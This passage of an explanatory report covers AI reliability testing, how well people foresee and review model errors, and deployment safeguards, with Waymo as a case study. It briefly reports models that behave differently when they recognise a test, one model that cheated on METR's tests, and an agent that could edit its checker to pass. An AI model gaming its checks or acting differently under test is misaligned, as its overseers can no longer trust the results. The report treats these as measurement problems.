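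Faulty questions can make a system look worse than it is. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks agents were significantly more accurate, and their confidence was usually better calibrated, since a wrong key makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence. Strong claims of reliability need an almost perfect answer key. If one key in 1,000 rejected the right answer, a flawless system would appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials.

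The scoring formula can be wrong as well. In an earlier version of the Princeton study, a statistical mistake gave any task an outcome consistency of zero unless all five runs ended the same way. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore looked no more consistent than one that succeeded three times. Outside readers spotted the error, and the researchers corrected it.

The hardest problem to measure is a model that behaves differently when its input shows that it is being tested. The Princeton team found that GAIA's name appeared in the file paths its agents received, which could have helped them find the published answers. Fable 5.2's output in the vending-machine simulation identified the exercise as a test. Neither case shows how much the clue changed the results. The Princeton team removed the name while making several other repairs, so a change in scores would not isolate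 the name's effect. A better experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the clue. If the failure rates differed, 30,000 failure-free trials with the clue would put no reliable limit on how often the model fails without the clue.

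## Whether people can tell where a system will fail

Most users don't have test results for their own kind of work, so they have to judge for themselves when to trust a system. They can guess beforehand which tasks it will handle, or check afterwards what it has produced. Experiments have found people unreliable at both, though many of these experiments used models that are now several years old.

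### Using difficulty as a guide

A natural rule is to trust a system on easy tasks and check its work on hard ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, examined this rule by comparing how hard people find a task with how often models get it right. It covered three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model built by scientists.

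Difficulty partly predicted where models would fail, because they were less accurate on tasks that people consider hard. But they also made mistakes on easy tasks, and newer models had improved mainly on the hard ones. The researchers conclude in their AlphaGalileo account, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that there is no "safe zone" in which a user can trust a model to work perfectly.

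When a new model improves more on hard tasks than on easy ones, difficulty becomes a worse guide to where it will fail. Suppose 80% of a firm's tasks look easy and the model fails on 2% of them, while the other 20% look hard and it fails on 20%. If employees check only the hard-looking tasks, they see 71% of the errors. A new model then halves the failure rate on the hard-looking tasks, while the rate on the easy-looking ones stays the same. The firm has fewer errors overall, but employees who follow the same rule now see only 56% of them.

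The rule could still be a good one even though no zone is perfectly safe. If a model got only one easy task in 100,000 wrong, most people could stop checking its easy work.

The study also found that newer models were much more likely than older ones to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. People tend to avoid questions more often as the questions get harder, but the models did not. That left users to catch the mistakes. They recognized which tasks were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them, even when they could reply "I'm not sure".

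These results are for older models. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but examples don't show how often models fail. The finding about avoidance holds up least well for newer models. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, declined most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer. Failures on easy tasks have lasted longer, as the clock-reading scores show.

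### Generalizing from one answer

People also judge a model by what they have already seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people extend that experience to new questions. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

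For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were regular enough for a small language model to predict from the questions which pairs would cause them. Given one pair that changed expectations and one that didn't, the model ranked the former higher 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the answer to the first question was right. Its predictions also suggest that people react more to a wrong answer than to a right one.

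But models don't follow the same regularities. In one case, Llama-2 70B, the largest model in its family, correctly tracked which positions three friends were playing in a soccer match after they swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at a line of basic arithmetic.

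A model that can do more can serve its users worse if they misjudge where it will fail. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and every answer they get is right. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers they get are wrong.

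To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, each question scores

*b* if the model is right, and *α* × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong.

The weight *α* is larger when misplaced trust does more harm. It equals *t*/(1 − *t*) for a user who wants confidence of at least *t* before relying on the model, so at a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same formula for penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1.

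| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%, behind even Alpaca, a small and much weaker model. The researchers suggest this happens because people who see a capable model succeed become overconfident about what else it can do.

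The table does show the reversal, but the gap is only 0.013, and chance might account for it because each score rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At a threshold of 99%, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the figures imply that people's confidence in those answers averaged a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Someone who required 99% confidence before using a model wouldn't use either one at 60%. The confidence figures are also predictions by the small language model trained on the survey. The stronger finding is that people were moderately confident in wrong answers from both models.

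### Consultants using GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured management consultants' work rather than surveying their expectations. The study introduced the word "jagged". The working paper appeared in September 2023, and the peer-reviewed journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

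The researchers recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and measured how well each performed without help. They then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which involved generating ideas, analysing a market and writing persuasively. GPT-4 was good at this, and consultants who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the lower half at the start improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

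The researchers chose the other assignment because GPT-4 would get it wrong. It was a brand strategy case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the right recommendation depended on details in the interviews that changed the meaning of the numbers. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed those details.

| | Correct recommendations on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
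| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% |

The two groups with GPT-4 averaged 19 percentage points below the group without it. The participants were experienced professionals doing familiar work, and most of those without GPT-4 solved the case. Those with GPT-4 were free to ignore its analysis, but many accepted it and reached the wrong conclusion. Harvard Business School attributes the failure to over-reliance on the AI.

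The 19-point loss doesn't measure how much AI harms consulting as a whole, because the researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. If one assignment in twenty were like the brand case, the average loss across all assignments would be about one point. A firm might accept that in return for faster and better work on the other nineteen, but it might not if its largest contracts were like the brand case.

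The journal version still concerns GPT-4, and a current model may well solve this particular case, so the experiment is little help in identifying which consulting tasks are risky now. Its lasting finding is that the consultants knew enough to do the task but had no signal that they should use their own knowledge instead of the AI's answer. A newer model that fails on subtler cases would give them even less reason for suspicion.

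### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A 2025 trial by METR suggests that people find it hard even to notice when an AI system helps them and when it doesn't, which is one way they might learn its limits. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they intended to do on open-source projects they knew very well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Domenic, one of the participants, gives the total as 246 tasks.

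Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. On a task that took 119 minutes with AI, a typical developer would have guessed that AI saved about half an hour, when it had actually added 19 minutes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, their review of research on people working with AI, that outside experts who forecast the result also expected a large gain.

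The trial measured speed, and judging speed is different from judging whether an answer is right. Programmers can see from a failed test that their code is wrong, but they can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Still, if people can't tell whether a tool is helping them with work they know well, their impressions are a poor basis for deciding when to use it.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, involving 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for these ten and by 4% for the newly recruited developers. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

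METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the developers who expected the most from AI didn't take part. Some refused because they would have had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited.

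METR thinks AI now probably speeds developers up, and by more than the raw figures suggest. But the trial can't show whether developers have become better judges of how much AI helps, and it couldn't test the beliefs of those most convinced that it saves them time.

### Why checking gets harder as models improve

If people can't foresee a model's mistakes, they may still catch them by reviewing its output. How many they catch depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

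Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the reviewer flags 125, of which 80 (64%) are wrong. If a better model gets only 10 wrong, the reviewer flags about 58, of which 8 (14%) are wrong. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but most flags now waste time, so a sensible reviewer learns to let suspicious answers pass. Margondai and colleagues also cite research showing that people's attention declines over time when they monitor a system that rarely fails.

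A better model can therefore let more errors through, at least for a while. The share of answers that are wrong and get past the reviewer is

*error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)*

The figures below are invented.

| Model's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% |

When the model's error rate halves, the reviewer checks less carefully and more errors get through. When the error rate falls to 1%, fewer errors get through than at the start, even though the reviewer catches almost none. But a firm that still assumed its reviewer caught 80% of errors would expect an error rate of only 0.2% after review, less than a quarter of the true rate.

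Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment with recruiters that fits this pattern. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the consultants study, gave some recruiters a high-quality AI and others a deliberately imperfect one. Those with the better AI examined résumés less carefully and made worse decisions. A 2025 survey covered 319 office workers and 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That isn't always a mistake, since people should check a reliable tool less, and the survey couldn't establish whether the workers' confidence was justified.

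Plausible mistakes are hard to catch, even for experts. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. These specialists could check the suggestions against the images, while an amateur reading a confident answer about tenancy law has much less to go on. *AI Performs Good Enough* (Grawitch, 2026) argues that people without expertise judge answers by how clear and well organized they are, and that these qualities are a weaker sign of a good answer now that a model can produce them on demand.

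Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In a 2024 study, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Radiologists in another study gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most used simple classifiers that predate current language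 models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

If current models behave similarly, human review will help most on tasks the reviewer could have done better alone. Such tasks become rarer as models improve, and reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The 2025 study that reported this covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so a loss of skill is possible but not established.

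### What helps people judge better

To measure how well its reviewers catch errors, a firm can plant known errors in the work and count how many they find, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, because reviewers will catch crude ones more easily. Planting errors also makes them more common, which might help reviewers stay alert.

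Telling people how their past decisions turned out should help them learn where a model is weak, but this feedback is often slow or missing. A consultant may wait a year to learn that a brand strategy was wrong. Even when feedback is quick, people may learn slowly, as they do in Gans's model. Margondai and colleagues recommend showing users a system's actual errors. They cite in support a mammography experiment that shows how badly people can do when an AI misleads them, but it didn't test whether seeing such errors beforehand would have protected them.

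Showing users a model's confidence can help only if that confidence indicates how likely the model is to be right. A 2024 study found that language models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, regardless of their accuracy. In the Princeton tests, the most accurate agent's confidence ratings barely separated its successes from its failures. Such ratings would falsely reassure users.

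Margondai and colleagues combined simulations with data from 557 decision-makers in organizations and found that features explaining how an AI works brought people's trust closer to its actual reliability. They also found that these features made some users, especially extraverts, feel less in control. Matching trust to reliability more closely should improve decisions, but a firm would still need to measure the decisions themselves.

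Training people to use a system can backfire. On the brand case, the consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the overview, by more than ten percentage points. Learning to use the tool may have made them more willing to rely on it. The overview taught them how to get more out of GPT-4. A lesson on where GPT-4 fails, perhaps drawn from a published capability profile, might have had a different effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

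Another approach is to give the reviewer a second AI to find fault. In experiments on *debate*, two capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% in one 2024 study, where the debaters had information the judge lacked. Later research found that the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. An employee checking a tax return usually has the same files as the model and lacks only the expertise to interpret them, so debate may help much less there.

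## Deploying a system that will sometimes fail

Neither testing nor human review removes every error, so a firm that wants to use AI has to decide how much harm from the remaining errors it will accept. That harm depends on what happens after a mistake as well as on the error rate, so the same model can be safe enough for one job and far too risky for another.

### What an error costs

For each use of a system,

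*expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody notices it in time × cost of an unnoticed error*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has a model that makes a mistake in 2% of uses, and wants it to draft letters and send payments. An employee reads each letter before mailing it and misses one mistake in ten. Correcting a wrong letter costs $50. Payments average $5,000 and go out immediately, and the firm can't recover money sent to the wrong account. Automating either job saves $4 per use after the cost of any checking.

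| | Error rate | Share of errors nobody notices in time | Cost of each | Expected harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that an employee reviews | 2% | 10% | $50 | $0.10 |
| Payment with no check | 2% | 100% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Payment that a clerk approves | 2% | 10% | $5,000 | $10 |
| Payment that a program checks against the invoice | 2% | 1% | $5,000 | $1 |

The firm should automate the letters. It should not let the model send payments unchecked, because the firm would lose $100 to save $4. Without a check, it would need a model that errs less than once in 1,250 payments, and showing that would take about 3,750 trials without a mistake. A clerk's approval isn't enough either. The program makes the payments worth automating without improving the model.

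This calculation treats the existing process as flawless. If clerks now send one payment in 200 to the wrong account, their errors cost the firm an average of $25 per payment. With no checks, a model that erred once in 333 payments would reduce that to $15, so the firm would gain $14 per payment by switching, including the $4 saving. If the firm insisted on a model that almost never erred, it would keep the clerks' higher error rate.

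Average losses can also be misleading, because many failures may happen at once. A clerk usually makes mistakes one at a time, whereas a faulty update could make a model misdirect thousands of payments in one morning. A firm that can absorb a $5,000 loss every week may not survive a year's worth of those losses in one day. Failures may also harm people who get none of the savings, such as pedestrians near a driverless car.

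Deployers rarely know the error rate in actual use, but they can often tell whether a mistake is reversible. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of errors. Nobody has tested this framework in practice, but reversibility is the main difference between the letters and the payments.

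### A written operating domain

An *operating domain* is the written range of tasks, users and conditions in which a system is permitted to work. It reduces errors by excluding conditions in which the system often fails or is untested. Suppose half of a firm's questions are routine, and a model gets 10.5% of all questions wrong but only 1% of the routine ones. Restricting it to routine questions would cut its error rate to 1%, but it would then answer only half the questions.

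Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs them in 13 areas of the United States. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out where in California the cars may operate and on what types of road. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that until November 2026 Waymo allowed the cars on freeways in only five of the 13 areas. The company also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

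An operating domain protects people only if the system can recognize the domain's limits. On 6 November Waymo changed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three of the cars drove through coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). In all, 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. A car's map shows every freeway, but not a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. A car can therefore follow a ban on all freeways by consulting its map, though such a ban is much cruder than a rule about closures.

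Office work has the same difficulty. A letting agency could limit a model to reading ordinary leases, but it would then need a way to spot unusual ones.

### Handing cases to a person

A system can pass cases to a person when it is uncertain or when the input looks unfamiliar. How much this helps depends on how well these warning signals pick out the errors. Suppose a model would get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and hands over 100 cases, and the person corrects 90% of the errors in them. If a good signal puts 15 of the errors among those 100 cases, between six and seven errors remain. If the signal is useless, only about two of the errors will be among them, and about 18 will remain, even though the firm pays for the same amount of human work.

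The person also needs time to respond. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a remote worker a request for help, but Infobae notes that this isn't always enough when conditions on a fast road change abruptly. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 290 metres while it waits ten seconds for an answer.

Human helpers make mistakes too. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the car was correct to stop, and the worker's mistake led to the violation.

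A single event can affect a whole fleet at once, and a support team large enough for an ordinary day would then be far too small. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, Head Topics reports. If 1,000 cars needed help at the same time and each took one of 20 workers a minute, clearing the queue would take 50 minutes.

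### Checking by a program or a formal proof

A conventional program doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, so it can catch errors that a second model would repeat. Before a payment goes out, a program can check that the payee is on an approved list, that the amount matches the invoice, and that nobody has already paid it. Each check is simple enough to test thoroughly.

A very unreliable model can be useful if a reliable checker tests its answers. If a model solves a puzzle in one attempt out of 100 and a program recognizes correct solutions, the system needs about 100 attempts on average and never gives the user a wrong solution. Formal proofs in a language such as Lean offer the same kind of protection for mathematics and some software, because a program can check a proof regardless of how the model found it.

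But a checker tests only what someone has specified. A fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier would pass all three payment rules. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes what the customer wanted. No program can check most advice on tenancy law.

The model also must not be able to tamper with the check. An agent that can read or edit its checker may pass without doing the work, much as GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tests.

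### Asking several models

When no program can check an answer, a firm might ask several models and take the majority answer. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three get the same 8% of questions wrong and make their other mistakes independently, voting lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8.1%.

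Measurements suggest that models' mistakes overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a direct relationship between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so having models vote on answers may not become more useful as they improve.

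A firm can still use disagreement between models to decide which answers to check. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so at least one had the right answer in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority was wrong. Sending every split vote to a lawyer would have flagged those cases, but with 15 models of varying quality, it would probably have flagged a great many correct answers too.

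### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new version to a few users first, watches for failures and returns to the old version if they appear. This limits the number of people a fault can affect before anyone notices it. Suppose a new version makes a $5,000 mistake once in 10,000 uses, and the developer takes four days to discover the fault and withdraw the version. The expected loss is $2 million at a million uses a day, but $2,000 at 1,000 uses a day.

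The small release also makes the fault harder to find. With 1,000 uses a day, the mistake has only a 33% chance of occurring in the first four days, and it takes about 30 days for that chance to reach 95%. A developer who expands the release after a week without failures has learned little about rare ones.

Waymo's freeway service shows that rollback is useful and repair is difficult. The company introduced the service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, which meant updating their software. By the end of July the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In the autumn they began entering closed lanes again. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard",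 and Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide.

The pauses kept the problem contained. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that its cars kept running on ordinary streets. But the repair had not worked, and road crews were exposed to the danger while Waymo found that out. A repaired version needs new evidence, unlike a return to an old version with a known record.

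Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but there is similar doubt about whether the update worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found that most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

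Xavier recommends deciding in advance which incidents will trigger stricter controls or suspension. For example, a taxi company could commit to taking its cars off freeways after a second one enters a closed lane. Managers then wouldn't have to weigh the danger against lost income in the middle of a crisis. But no trigger will help with a failure that nobody notices, such as a mistake in a lease that the tenant may not discover for years.

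### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's later breakdown gives the same intersection figure.

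On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. The figures imply about three such crashes instead of about 58. Allowing only for chance, a count that small is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Because companies report even tiny scrapes, the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table gives crashes per million miles on ordinary roads from 2021 to 2024.

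| | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate | Human drivers' rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's miles and human drivers' miles are distributed differently across the four cities, but this has a negligible effect on the total. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it is very weak evidence. The study is a preprint awaiting peer review, and its authors acknowledge that judging which crashes a person would report is subjective.

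The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS data give 1.28. Waymo adds an estimate of injury crashes that nobody reported to the police and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers made neither adjustment and included the wider region around the city. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers under Waymo's method and 76% fewer under the IIHS method.

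Critics also ask which human drivers the cars should have to outperform. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". Including older cars in the comparison could also make Waymo look better, but only slightly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars are empty when they crash, as they were in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study.

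Crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to cars that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or add to traffic by driving around empty. None of the comparisons covers freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. Waymo has also driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over the same distance.

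Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

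### Why an open-ended assistant is harder to bound

A driverless taxi does one task in a permitted area with a small set of possible actions, whereas a general assistant accepts any request. A user who wants help with a letter to a landlord may be asking for legal advice without mentioning the law. A company could bar the assistant from answering legal questions, but it would need another program to detect them. If 5% of a million daily requests are for legal advice and the program catches 95% of those, the assistant would still answer 2,500 of them a day.

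A chatbot's failures are also harder to count than a self-driving car's. Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drive, but a wrong answer leaves no physical evidence, and users can't report errors they haven't noticed. A developer can have experts grade a sample of conversations, but this is slow and covers only subjects the experts know.

Stopping is also less straightforward. A taxi can usually pull over, although this may block an ambulance. An agent that stops halfway through changing a trip may have cancelled the old flight without booking the new one.

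It is often easier to limit what an assistant can do than what people can ask it. An assistant with no access to the firm's bank account can't send a payment, whatever a user types. Conventional software outside the model can also let the assistant read files without changing them, cap its spending at $50 or hold every email as a draft until someone approves it. These restrictions limit the harm an error can cause, even when nobody knows the error rate. They don't protect against bad advice that a person reads and follows.

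### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or lenders use to judge borrowers. Developers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and state their accuracy in the instructions. They must also make human oversight possible, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Firms that use the system must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

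The Act doesn't require that a system never fail, and it sets no general maximum error rate. The appropriate level of performance depends on the system's intended purpose, so the standard can be stricter for sending payments than for drafting letters, but the Act leaves much to later standards and courts. The purpose of a general assistant is hard to define, so a firm that puts one to a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties under the Act.

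These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

California ties approval of driverless cars much more closely to a stated use. To get a permit to offer rides, a company must identify its operating domain and describe common conditions that restrict its cars, according to the California DMV. Proposed rules from the California DMV (2025) would also require the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. The regulator can then withdraw part of the permission, as it did with freeways.

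The same proposal calls for test distances of up to 100,000 miles within the domain. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car has fewer than about 30 crashes per million miles, over seven times the human rate in the IIHS study. The permit therefore also has to rest on other evidence and on monitoring the cars after approval. Sierra Daily News reports that under rules updated in 2026, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave. This lets officials change the domain as quickly as an emergency changes, if the cars respond to the order.

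### Whether to deploy

Vishal Sikka, who co-wrote *Hallucination Stations*, argues that nobody should rely on language-model agents for critical functions. The paper's proof doesn't establish this for most agents, but the limits of testing support his view where one mistake could kill hundreds of people. In such jobs his advice is sound unless a separate mechanism, backed by its own evidence, prevents the model's mistakes from causing that harm.

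Many engineers consider it normal to build a dependable system from parts that sometimes fail. They restrict its use, add checks and monitor how it performs. Before releasing new driving software, Waymo prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. This approach has worked well on ordinary streets. But the combined effect of several safeguards is easy to overestimate. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors let through 1% if they fail independently, and as much as 10% if they miss the same errors.

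Others argue that waiting for near-perfect machines also harms people. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, based on the year-end total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. If people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 310 more injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, or about 120 by the rates in the IIHS study.

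Both figures assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, so they are too high if robotaxis spend more time empty. Streetsblog adds that human drivers are too low a standard, because public transport is far safer than either. Still, even the smaller figure represents substantial harm from delay.

That drawback exists only where a system already does better than whatever it would replace. Waymo has good evidence that its cars do so on ordinary streets but has published no such comparison for freeways. California's decision to allow the cars on ordinary streets and bar them from freeways fits that evidence better than full approval or a complete ban would have.

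## When the surprise is a strength

Sometimes a model does better than its tests suggested, and that can be dangerous too. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't break into computer networks, it may release the model to millions of people without the protections such an ability calls for.

A developer who claims that a system lacks a dangerous ability has to show that it rarely succeeds, even for people who try much harder than the testers did. This is the reverse of a reliability claim, which requires showing that the system rarely fails.

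### Why failing a test proves little

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret. The instructions may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool it needed, or it might have succeeded on another attempt, so test results are a lower bound on capability.

The statistics behind the rule of three also apply here. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Even a 5% success rate would be useless in an office, but it gives someone who can make 50 independent attempts a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

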